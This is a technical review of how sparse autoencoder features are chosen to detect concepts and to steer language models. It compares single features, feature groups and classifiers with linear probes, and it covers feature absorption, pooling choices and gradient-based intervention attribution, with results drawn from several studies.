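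Comparing the features only on texts that contain "wait" also favours the revision feature, and it requires no training. Like the probe, this comparison depends on some ordinary texts containing "wait". If none did, the comparison would have no ordinary texts to use. The word feature would fire on 60% of the reasoning texts and the revision feature on 54%, with no false alarms from either. The revision feature would then add nothing to the word feature, so including it would not improve the probe.

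## How well do selected features detect the concept compared with a probe?

The simplest detector flags every text on which one selected feature's pooled activation exceeds a cutoff. It has no fitted weights. Another option is to train a small classifier on the activations of the k highest-ranked features. Selecting the features still requires no probe, but the classifier has fitted weights. Both detectors are usually compared with a probe trained on the model's raw activations, which doesn't use the autoencoder.

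A good classifier can do well even with a bad ranking, so doing well with one feature is much stronger evidence for the ranking than doing well with 128.

### One feature against a probe

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, contains the largest comparison of single features with probes. Its 500 concepts come from an online catalogue where a language model described each feature in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as negatives. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. The test texts included hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense.

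They tested two ways to choose a feature. One used the feature whose description had supplied the concept. The other computed every feature's AUROC on the training texts and took the highest, which is a selection from activations and labels without a probe. These are the average AUROCs on the test texts, over two layers in each of two models:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.942 |
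| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Feature with the highest AUROC on the training texts | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| Feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 |

Choosing a feature by labels instead of by description closes about nine-tenths of the gap between a single feature and the probe, without changing the dictionary. Much of the poor performance of single features in this benchmark therefore comes from the descriptions. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic descriptions lean towards particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

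The remaining gap of about 0.02 is small, but so is the lead over word counts. The training texts also have a confound, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the negatives. A feature that detects GPT-4o-mini's style could therefore score well in the selection. The hard negatives would expose such a feature, but they occur only in the test set. Putting some of them in the training set might improve the selection.

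Most concepts are rare in real text, so the team also tested with 3,600 added negatives, which reduced positives to about 1% of the examples. The probe's F1 fell from about 0.91 to between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the layer, while the F1 of the feature chosen by description fell from 0.70–0.78 to 0.24–0.32. The F1 comparison leaves out the feature chosen by AUROC, so we don't know how well that feature detects rare concepts. The paper also describes the pooling as the maximum in the method but as the mean in the results, which matters for reproducing the numbers.

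Some concepts leave a much larger gap. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, studied a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain belongs to a helix, a strand or a coil. Every position has its own label and its own activations, so pooling isn't an issue. From a dictionary of 2,048 features, the team took the one with the highest F1 for each label:

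| Label | Best single feature | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Strand | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The comparison even favours the features, because the team chose and scored them on the same proteins but tested the probe on proteins that weren't in its training data. This F1 also uses a loose measure of recall, which counts a whole helix as found if the detector marks a single position in it.

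A probe trained on all 2,048 features reached about 97% of the raw probe's F1. The dictionary therefore keeps nearly all the linearly readable information about helices and strands, but spreads it over many features. In the later part of the model, which generates the coordinates, the figure was about 82%, so the dictionary itself loses more there.

How well a single feature works depends a lot on the label. For amino acid identity, the best features had an average F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.36 for the best single coordinates of the activation vector. Averaged over all the labels in this part of the model, the best feature beat the best coordinate by only about 0.03.

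Incomplete labels can also make a good detector look bad. When Jedryszek and colleagues scored helix probes against a database that records only experimentally studied regions, the F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.85 against complete labels. The complete labels showed that 90% of the apparent false positives were real helices. A toxicity feature would also score too low if the annotators had missed many toxic comments.

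### High scores for the wrong reason

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single feature in each of their 113 tasks. From the 128 features with the largest mean differences, they took the one that worked best alone, in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. Here are some of the results:

| Task | What the feature responds to, according to its description | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
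| Contains the phrase "living room" | Living rooms and parlours | 0.999 |
| Fake news | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| Athlete plays basketball | Basketball teams, players and terms | 0.943 |
| Spam | Text messaging | 0.907 |
| Text written by an AI | Statistical or numerical data | 0.816 |
| Headline from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers | 0.782 |
| News topic (three tasks) | Mathematical or programming notation | 0.988–0.991 |

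The same feature is best for all three news tasks, even though each task covers a different topic. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute its success to text length. Someone who saw an AUROC of 0.99 on only one of these tasks would think the feature detected that topic perfectly.

The feature for AI-written text mostly fires on full stops and other punctuation, despite its description. The team had read the features at the last token, which in that labelled set was more often a full stop for AI texts and a space for human texts. A probe on the raw activations learned the same shortcut. When the team ran the probe on millions of tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation.

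Even a correct feature can be narrower than its label. The living-room feature separated English texts almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. It didn't fire on the French phrase, and in a test with 15 languages it responded most strongly to English.

A single feature may have an advantage when some labels are wrong, because it can't learn as much from them. One of the 113 tasks is to recognise grammatical sentences, and its best feature, from a larger dictionary, seems to fire on ungrammatical ones. Many of the sentences on which it contradicted the label were ungrammatical. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the single feature did better than a classifier on 128 features, which clearly beat a raw probe. But the three methods were about equally accurate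 over all 1,000 sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the rest. Its advantage is therefore more useful for finding labelling errors than for classifying new sentences.

### Splitting, absorption and the letter S

Feature splitting explains part of the gap between one feature and a probe. If a dictionary has separate features for insults, threats and slurs, each one can detect only some of the toxic comments. A probe trained on raw activations doesn't have this problem, because it uses the activation vector before the encoder splits it into features.

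Absorption is harder to notice because a general feature exists and looks right. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, s for "starts with S" and t for the word itself. If each direction has its own feature, both features need an activation of 1, and the older sparsity penalty, which sums the activations, is 2. If the feature for "short" instead has the decoder direction (s + t)/√2, a single activation of 1.41 gives the same reconstruction. The penalty is smaller and only one feature is active. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the letter S, and the general feature does not activate on this word.

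An invented example shows what this does to a ranking. The dataset has 1,000 occurrences of words that start with S (the positives) and 1,000 of words that don't (the negatives). A general S feature would otherwise fire at strength 5 on all the positives and on 2% of the negatives. But ten common words, including "she" and "should", occur 40 times each, making up 40% of the positives. Each has its own feature, which fires at strength 10 on that word and nowhere else, and the general feature no longer fires on any of the ten. The dictionary also has a feature for words that begin with an s sound. It fires at strength 5 on 85% of the positives, since it misses words like "she", and on 10% of the negatives, such as "city".

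| Score | General feature without absorption | General feature with absorption | s-sound feature | Feature for one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| F1, cutoff at zero | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Mean difference | 4.9 | 2.9 | 3.75 | 0.4 |
| Standardised difference | 9.9 | 1.61 | 2.27 | 0.29 |
| Frequency difference | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
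| Frequency ratio, no constant added | 50 | 30 | 8.5 | infinite |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Absorption barely changes the general S feature's precision but lowers its recall to 0.60. The s-sound feature now beats it on F1 and on every ranking score except the frequency ratio. The frequency ratio ranks the ten single-word features first, while the other scores rank them too low for anyone to look at them. Yet the general feature and the ten single-word features together would find every positive, with only 20 false alarms.

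Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described this problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and measured it with the same kind of spelling task:

1. They train a probe on the raw activations to recognise the first letter of a word.
2. For each letter, they find the main features by training small classifiers on a growing number of features. If one more feature raises the F1 by more than a fixed amount, they count it as another piece of a split concept.
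3. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features fires.
4. For each of these words, they estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's ability to name the first letter. They count the word as absorbed if one feature clearly contributes most and its decoder direction points partly along the probe's weights.

The raw probe shows in step 3 that the model represents the letter even though the main features do not activate, and it provides the direction for the letter in step 4. The classifiers in step 2 are also trained, so the whole measurement depends on trained weights.

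Part of the check needs no training. One can list the positives on which the selected feature doesn't fire, then look for features that fire on many of these and on almost no negatives. In the example, this would find all ten word features. It wouldn't show whether those features represent the initial S itself or merely respond to words that happen to start with it, which is why the check also uses the probe's direction.

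### Joining features without fitting weights

A group of features can also detect a concept without a trained classifier if we flag an example whenever at least one of them fires. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compares such groups with single features on two sets of photographs. People had labelled one set, of birds, with 312 attributes such as beak colour, and the other with 80 kinds of object.

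One-to-one matching gives each attribute the feature with the highest F1, counting a feature as present if its activation is above zero. Many-to-one matching builds a group step by step:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the positive examples.
2. Remove the positives on which it fires.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the positives that remain, and add it to the group.
4. Repeat until the group reaches its maximum size or a new feature no longer improves the group's F1.

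Step 2 keeps out the duplicates that often appear in a ranking of individual features.

Groups of up to three features matched the attributes better than single features for all four types of autoencoder tested, but they still scored well below a linear probe on the model's own activations. These scores already account for chance matches, since the team subtracts the score that an untrained autoencoder gets with the same procedure.

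"Best match" in steps 1 and 3 can mean different things. The paper uses

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\, P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where P is precision and R is recall. With β = 1 this is F1, and smaller values give more weight to precision. The letter S shows why this matters. With β = 0.5, the procedure starts with the s-sound feature, adds "she" and "should", and has an F1 of 0.92 with three features. It then adds the general S feature and stops at 0.94. With β = 0.25, it starts with the general feature and adds one word at a time. After three features its F1 is only 0.80, but with all eleven it reaches 0.99. The bird photographs gave the same pattern, in which smaller values of β needed larger groups and tended to end with higher scores. The paper recommends 0.5 as a compromise.

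The rule "at least one fires" suits a concept split by kind, such as one with a feature for each S word, but not a concept that combines properties. The paper's example of splitting is "striped belly", divided into a feature for stripes and one for bellies. Under this rule, a bird with a striped wing would also count as having a striped belly. Detecting such a combination requires both features to fire at once, or a classifier that can weigh them. The formula for the final score combines the features with "and", but the algorithm and the rest of the paper use "or".

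The team also tested whether the matched features respond to the attribute itself. They had an image model edit photographs to change only one thing, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept 2,933 pairs of bird photographs and 2,534 pairs in which an object was removed. In autoencoders that keep only the k largest activations, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better, up to about 2,000 features, but their matched features responded less reliably to the edits. A larger dictionary contains more features that merely occur alongside an attribute, and some of these get matched to it. The team therefore recommends moderate dictionary sizes.

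### A classifier on k selected features

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether classifiers on selected features would help someone who already has ordinary probes. They selected the k features with the largest absolute mean differences at the last token and trained an L1-penalized logistic regression on them. They used k = 16 for a detector a person could inspect and k = 128 for better performance. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features.

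They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, trying ten settings for each: logistic regression, logistic regression on the principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Someone using these methods has to choose one before seeing the test results, so for each task they selected the method with the highest AUROC on validation data. They did this once from the raw-activation classifiers alone and once with the feature classifiers added, then compared the two choices on the test set.

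With up to 1,024 training texts and balanced classes, this rule picked a feature classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly lower than without them. The team had expected features to help more when the data are poor, because a small set of meaningful features should leave a classifier less room to fit noise. They tested four such conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result |
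|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positives | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
| Different test texts | Translations, altered names or harder examples, in eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions the validation data don't resemble the test data, so the team compared one feature classifier directly with logistic regression. They repeated the first three conditions on Llama 3.1 8B and got the same result.

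With few labels, the rule often chose feature classifiers, but this is weak evidence of their quality because many methods had perfect validation scores and the team broke ties in favour of the features.

To explain the failures on different test texts, they had a language model rank the eight features with the largest mean differences for each of three tasks by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the new texts for two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the third needed all eight. These gains are much smaller than the losses from changing the texts, so irrelevant features aren't the main cause of the failures. The relevant features also generalize poorly, as the living-room feature showed.

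The results are evidence against using features to improve detection. The study didn't compare the mean difference with another ranking in these conditions, so we can't tell whether ranking by mean difference selected the wrong features. Newer types of autoencoder did slightly better than older ones, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Reading more than the last token

The choice of pooling can make a weak result look like a success. In earlier work on questions about bioweapons, Bricken and colleagues found that feature classifiers did slightly better than raw probes. They used each feature's maximum over the text for the classifiers, and the maximum of each coordinate of the activation vector for the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that taking the maximum suits the coordinates poorly, because they have no meaning individually.

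They tried maximum pooling on 60 of their tasks. With the last token only, feature classifiers beat the raw probes in 2.2% of tasks. With the maximum for the features and still only the last token for the raw probes, they won 19.6%. The team then gave the raw side a better method too, a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \omega_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{t'} e^{x_{t'} \cdot q}}$$

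Here x_t is the activation vector at token t. The learned vector q sets each token's weight, and v is used to detect the concept at each token. Adding this probe to the candidates reduced the features' share of wins to 8.7%. More than half of the features' apparent gain had come from using more of the text.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, explain why a few tokens can be enough. They studied concept directions in the raw activations and found that most tokens belonging to a concept score no higher than unrelated tokens, but a small group scores far above the rest. Detectors that used only these high-scoring tokens beat the other methods. On comments labelled by emotion, for example, their F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the mean over tokens and 0.21 for the last token. Including more than the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens made the results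 worse.

Flagging a text when it contains one such token is maximum pooling with a high cutoff. Goldberg and colleagues' experiments suggest that a cutoff at zero makes a feature less precise, especially on long texts, where weak accidental activations add up. But the experiments did not test sparse autoencoder features, and sparse autoencoders already remove many of the small values.

### A handful of positive examples

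A shortage of positive examples was one reason to avoid a trained probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested 13 combinations of probe and pooling on spam emails and on dishonest answers. Some were linear probes on the raw activations, some used 1,024 features selected by absolute mean difference, some compared a text with the average of each class, and one learned which tokens to use. They trained each combination with many more negative examples than positive ones, and again with equal numbers.

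The table shows the average benefit of the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives found when 1% of the negatives cause a false alarm.

| Test texts | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
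| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The gain in AUROC nearly disappears with 50 or more positive examples, and little of it carries over from emails to text messages. The averages combine results from different kinds of probe, so they are evidence about the training set, not about whether features work better than raw activations.

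The feature-based probes differed more clearly from the others in another experiment, where GPT-4o-mini wrote additional spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 and their recall by 0.104. With ten or twenty times as many positives, most probes stopped improving or got worse, apparently because they learned the style of the artificial emails. The feature-based probes kept improving, while those that compare a text with class averages declined most.

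Selecting 1,024 features from so few positives barely narrows down the features active on them, though. In the dictionary used for Gemma 2 9B, about 408 features are active on an average token. With one positive example and last-token pooling, the 1,024 features with the largest differences probably include most of those that fire on that example, whether or not they relate to spam. The classifier then has to learn from the negatives which of these features are common in ordinary email.

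### How many features to keep

The mean difference favours features with large activations, which matters most when k is small. For the living-room task, one of the eight features with the largest mean differences separated the classes perfectly. The other seven had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.92, and one of them supposedly responds to technical terms from computing and engineering. Tyagi and Heimersheim report, citing Kantamneni and colleagues, that normalising the score helps when k is below 32, while the plain mean difference is enough for larger k. This makes sense because a list of 128 features has room for the good ones even if it includes several useless ones.

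How we normalise also matters. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest dividing by each feature's mean activation. If the classes are equally large, any feature that never fires on a negative example gets a score of 2, the maximum, even if it fires on only four positives. Among the invented toxicity features, C would rank first with 2.0, ahead of A with 1.73 and B with 0.11. The standardised difference avoids this problem.

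For detection alone, more features are usually better. In almost all of the 113 tasks, the results improved steadily as the number of features, k, grew from 1 to 512, and Tyagi and Heimersheim report that the gains tapered off at about 512. But a probe trained on the raw activations did at least as well on average and doesn't need an autoencoder, so someone willing to use 512 features might as well train a probe instead.

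Explaining a concept takes far fewer features. When the study of annotated images allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half the attributes used five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. The paper suggests that the dictionary hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten. The letter S is a partial exception because its eleven features have a clear explanation, though nobody could tell that from the number alone.

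A practical way to choose k is to plot the score on held-out texts for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and take the smallest k whose score is within sampling error of the best. With 1,000 test texts and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is almost one percentage point, so a gain of half a point from doubling k is no reason to keep the extra features. The final score must come from a third set of texts, not the ones used to choose k.

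The plot should include the raw probe and a classifier on k randomly chosen features. Random sets can do surprisingly well, as eight random neurons did in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues. If 128 selected features barely beat 128 random ones, most of the performance comes from fitting the classifier rather than from selecting the features, and the list is weak evidence of where the dictionary represents the concept.

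## Do the selected features change what the model does?

A feature can detect a concept almost perfectly without influencing what the model writes, as the "primary" feature in Gemma 2 does. To find out whether a feature has any influence, we have to change its activation and run the rest of the model.

### Ablation and steering

Zero-ablation deletes a feature's term a_i d_i at every token. Mean-ablation sets the activation to its average instead. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction, ε d_i, whether or not the feature was firing.

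Zero-ablation has no effect where the feature is already inactive, so it tests whether the model relies on the feature in the texts where it fires. Steering tests what the feature does when we strengthen it. For example, a feature for apologies might never fire on the test prompts. Ablating it would then change nothing, but adding its direction could still make the model apologise.

Both methods need a measurable output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer or the share of replies that refuse a request.

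### Predicting the effect from a gradient

Testing every feature separately is slow. With 16,384 features and 1,000 prompts, it takes 16 million runs of the model. Intervention attribution replaces them with one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights:

1. Choose an edit, such as zero-ablation, and an output F.
2. Run the model on a prompt and compute the gradient of F with respect to the layer's activations. For every coordinate at every token, the gradient gives the rate at which F changes when that coordinate increases.
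3. Multiply the edit by the gradient, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results.
4. Average over the prompts.

Let H stand for the layer's activations at all tokens of a prompt, and Δ(H) for the edit. The intervention attribution is then

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

For the zero-ablation of feature i, this becomes

$$\alpha_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t a_{it}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)\Big]$$

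where a_it is the feature's activation at token t and g_t is the gradient there. The formula resembles probe attribution, with the model's own gradient in place of the probe's weights, so it requires no training.

The result is a first-order estimate, because it assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate throughout the edit. Averaging over prompts can also hide effects. If an ablation raises the output by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the attribution is zero.

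### A better predictor with no effect

In an invented example, 1,000 of 2,000 prompts contain an insult. The output F is the log-odds that the model's reply begins with an apology. The layer has an insult feature and an apology feature, whose decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one. Each feature has an activation of 4 whenever it fires. Earlier layers use the insult to activate the apology feature. Later layers use only the apology feature, and F rises by 0.5 for each unit of the apology feature's activation.

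| | Insult feature | Apology feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on prompts with an insult | 95% | 70% |
| Fires on other prompts | 5% | 10% |
| Mean difference | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Standardised difference | 4.13 | 1.55 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Slope of F on the feature's activation, across prompts | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Attribution of adding 1 to the activation | 0 | 0.50 |
| Attribution of zero-ablation, on prompts with an insult | 0 | −1.4 |

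The insult feature is the better detector by every activation score, but deleting it at this layer is too late to change the reply. If the two features are independent within each class, regressing F on the insult feature's activation gives a slope of 0.27. The slope is above zero only because both features tend to fire on the same prompts, so anyone who reads it as a causal effect will wrongly expect deleting the insult feature to change the reply.

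### Why activations and outputs can't settle the question

Suppose a model has two activation coordinates, x₁ and x₂. One prompt has the activations (1, 0) and an output of 2, and another has (3, 0) and an output of 6. The output could be 2x₁, 2x₁ + 100x₂ or 2x₁ − 100x₂, since x₂ is zero on both prompts. If we add 0.1 to x₂, the output could therefore stay the same, rise by 10 or fall by 10.

The proof by Guo and colleagues generalises this example. Let V be the set of directions in which the observed activations differ from each other, including all combinations of them. For any vector ζ perpendicular to V, define

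$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

where x₁ is one of the observed activations. The new function gives the same output as F on every observed prompt, so every mean difference, correlation, rank test and probe coefficient stays the same. But the average effect of the edit changes by ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū lies even partly outside V, we can choose ζ to give the effect any size and either sign. The observations therefore can't determine the effect, unless we know something about the model that rules out such functions.

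Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in a group. Eleven activation vectors can differ along at most ten directions, while Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates at every token. A typical steering edit therefore lay almost entirely outside V. Such small groups make this nearly unavoidable, and the team notes that the result doesn't show how many directions a large collection of texts would cover. The argument would not apply if V filled the whole space.

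Activation scores could also predict features' effects well in practice, though nothing guarantees it. But anyone with a model's sparse autoencoder usually has the model too, and can compute its gradient instead of guessing the effects from activations.

### Three reasons why a regression misjudges an effect

A mean difference or a correlation doesn't predict how much the output will change. To get a prediction on the same scale as the attribution, Guo and colleagues regress the output on d_i · x, the component of the last token's activation vector along the feature's decoder direction. They then multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes to this component, which gives the probe-implied change, ρ.

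The gap between ρ and the attribution has an exact formula. Let γ be the average gradient, and β the slopes from a regression of the output on all coordinates at once. Let v be the change in all coordinates that usually accompanies the edit's change in d_i · x. Then ρ = v · β and α = ū · γ + e, which gives

$$\rho - \alpha = v \cdot (\beta - \gamma) + (v - \bar{u}) \cdot \gamma - e$$

with

$$e = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(H) - \bar{u}) \cdot (\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\big]$$

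The term v · (β − γ), called the Stein residual, appears when the output doesn't follow a straight line. Suppose an activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is its cube. The slope between the two groups is 1, but the gradient at both points is 3. For an edit that adds 1, the residual is 1 · (1 − 3) = −2.

The omitted-variable term, (v − ū) · γ, accounts for everything that changes along with the feature in natural text but not in the edit. In the apology example, when the insult feature is higher by 1 on a prompt, the apology feature is higher by 0.54 on average. Steering with the insult feature does not change the apology feature, so the regression overstates the effect by 0.54 × 0.5, or 0.27. The same error occurs when an ablation changes tokens that the regression ignores.

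The edit–gradient covariance e matters for ablation because the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose an activation x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the others, and the output is x²/4. Ablation changes x by 0 or −2, and the corresponding gradients are 0 and 1. The product of edit and gradient averages −1, but the average edit times the average gradient is only −0.5.

In this last example, ρ is −0.5 and the attribution is −1. The ablation actually changes the output by −0.5 on average, since the output falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and doesn't change on the others. The regression is therefore exactly right, and the gradient overstates the effect by a factor of two. The formula measures the distance from the first-order effect, which can differ from the effect of a finite edit.

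### Testing the predictions

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one dictionary at one layer of each model. They wrote prompts for eleven tasks, including naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word, finding antonyms and adding two numbers. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task.

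Most of the candidates came from FDFI, a method that measures how much each feature helps to predict the output while allowing for correlations among features. FDFI fits a linear regression on the feature activations, so it also requires training.

For these candidates, the attribution of a steering edit was typically only 3–5% of the regression slope. Part of this gap is noise, because slopes from such small groups are unreliable. But when the team simulated noise as the only cause, the ratio was typically 7–23%, depending on the model. In the real data, the Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each typically 40–90% as large as the slope.

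For very small steering edits, the attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly. This mainly confirms the calculation, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Ablation is a better test because its size doesn't depend on the experimenter:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, regression | Average error, gradient | Average error, regression |
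|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

These predictions use the gradient of the individual prompt, and the percentages leave out ablations that had no effect at all.

The regression does worse than chance because it uses only the last token. If a feature doesn't fire there, the regression predicts no change, and the team counts that as the wrong sign. The poor result therefore reflects the use of a single token more than it reflects regression in general. The team also fitted regressions to averages over all tokens, which almost removed this problem. Those regressions still predicted the opposite sign to the attribution for 16–54% of features, depending on the model and the type of average.

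The gradient becomes less reliable as the edits grow. When the team steered by an amount equal to a feature's highest activation, the attribution still had the correct sign for at least 93% of features, but it was wrong by more than half its size for 4–24% of them. At five times that amount, it was wrong by more than half its size for 39–74%. Templeton and colleagues set the bug feature to three times its highest activation in their test, so edits used in practice may be too large for the approximation.

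### Choosing features by their predicted effect

To change the output, we can rank features directly by intervention attribution. Guo and colleagues compared this with five other rules on 28 model-task combinations. For each combination, every rule chose the same number of features, at most ten. They then ablated each rule's whole set on prompts that the attribution hadn't used and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability, ignoring its sign.

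| Rule | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |

Attribution beat correlation, the rank test and the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations, and the mean difference in 24. In Gemma 2 2B, however, attribution did worse than FDFI and only as well as the mean difference. Its advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks, because resampling the tasks gives a confidence interval that includes zero. Its advantage over the mean difference is no longer significant after correction for the five comparisons.

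The test favours attribution, because the outcome is the quantity that attribution predicts. Attribution also selects the set with the largest predicted total effect, positive or negative, so its features all push the answer's probability in the same direction. The other rules rank features by absolute score, so they can pick features with opposing effects that partly cancel. A fairer test would measure each feature's effect separately before averaging. A large effect also isn't always useful, since an ablation that leaves the model unable to name the capital of France would score well on this measure.

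The lower half of the table has the most relevant comparison for choosing between probe-free scores and probes. In all four models, the mean difference selected features with much larger effects than the probe coefficient did. But the coefficient again came from the last token only, and the features it selected seem to fire rarely on new prompts, so ablating them changes little. The classes were also defined by the model's own output, as the third of the prompts on which it gave the correct answer the highest probability and the third on which it gave the lowest. Human labels such as "toxic" might have little to do with the model's output, so the mean difference could do worse with them.

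One of the team's examples shows how much the choice can matter. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature FDFI ranked first raised this to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes well. The team picked the example by a rule that required attribution to do better, so it illustrates the difference but isn't further evidence.

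### No selection rule wins every steering task

People often steer with many features at once. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared four rules for choosing the features. One uses the mean difference, one uses the frequency difference, one keeps features that rank high on both, and one uses mutual information. They added the decoder directions of features that were more active on positive examples, weighted by average activation, and subtracted those of features that were more active on negative examples.

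They tested three tasks. In knowledge conflicts, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model should follow the prompt. In the sentiment task, the continuation of a text should be positive, according to GPT-4o-mini. In detoxification, the model should continue a provocative prompt without toxic language. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

| Steering with | Llama 2 7B: conflicts | Sentiment | Toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts | Sentiment | Toxicity |
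|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Probe direction | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Features by mean difference | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Features by frequency difference | 68.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| Features by both | 70.0 | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
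| Features by mutual information | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

Mutual information is the best rule for sentiment in Llama 2 and the worst in Gemma 2. The mean difference ranks first on toxicity in both models, but last among the four rules on knowledge conflicts. The differences there are too small to matter, since results vary by one to four percentage points between runs. In Gemma 2, the difference-of-means vector, which needs no autoencoder, does slightly better on knowledge conflicts than any set of features.

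The probe row gives results for steering with the probe's own weight vector, not with features the probe selected, so the table doesn't compare probe attribution with the probe-free scores. The row shows that a direction can separate the classes and still be a poor way to change the output. In Gemma 2, steering with the probe direction improved results on knowledge conflicts and toxicity by only about one point.

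The high toxicity score for the mean difference in Llama 2 also needs some caution. With more features, the model produced meaningless text, which counts as non-toxic. The team therefore used only 100 features for that result, a number at which fluency was about the same as for the other rules. For the other results, it used the number of features that had worked best for each rule.

### Are the highest-ranked features the best ones?

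Liu and colleagues argue that such rankings miss useful features. As they increased the number of selected features from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with 50 chosen at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets did better than the original top 100. That result is weak evidence, because some random sets would do better by chance even if the features in these ranks were equally good.

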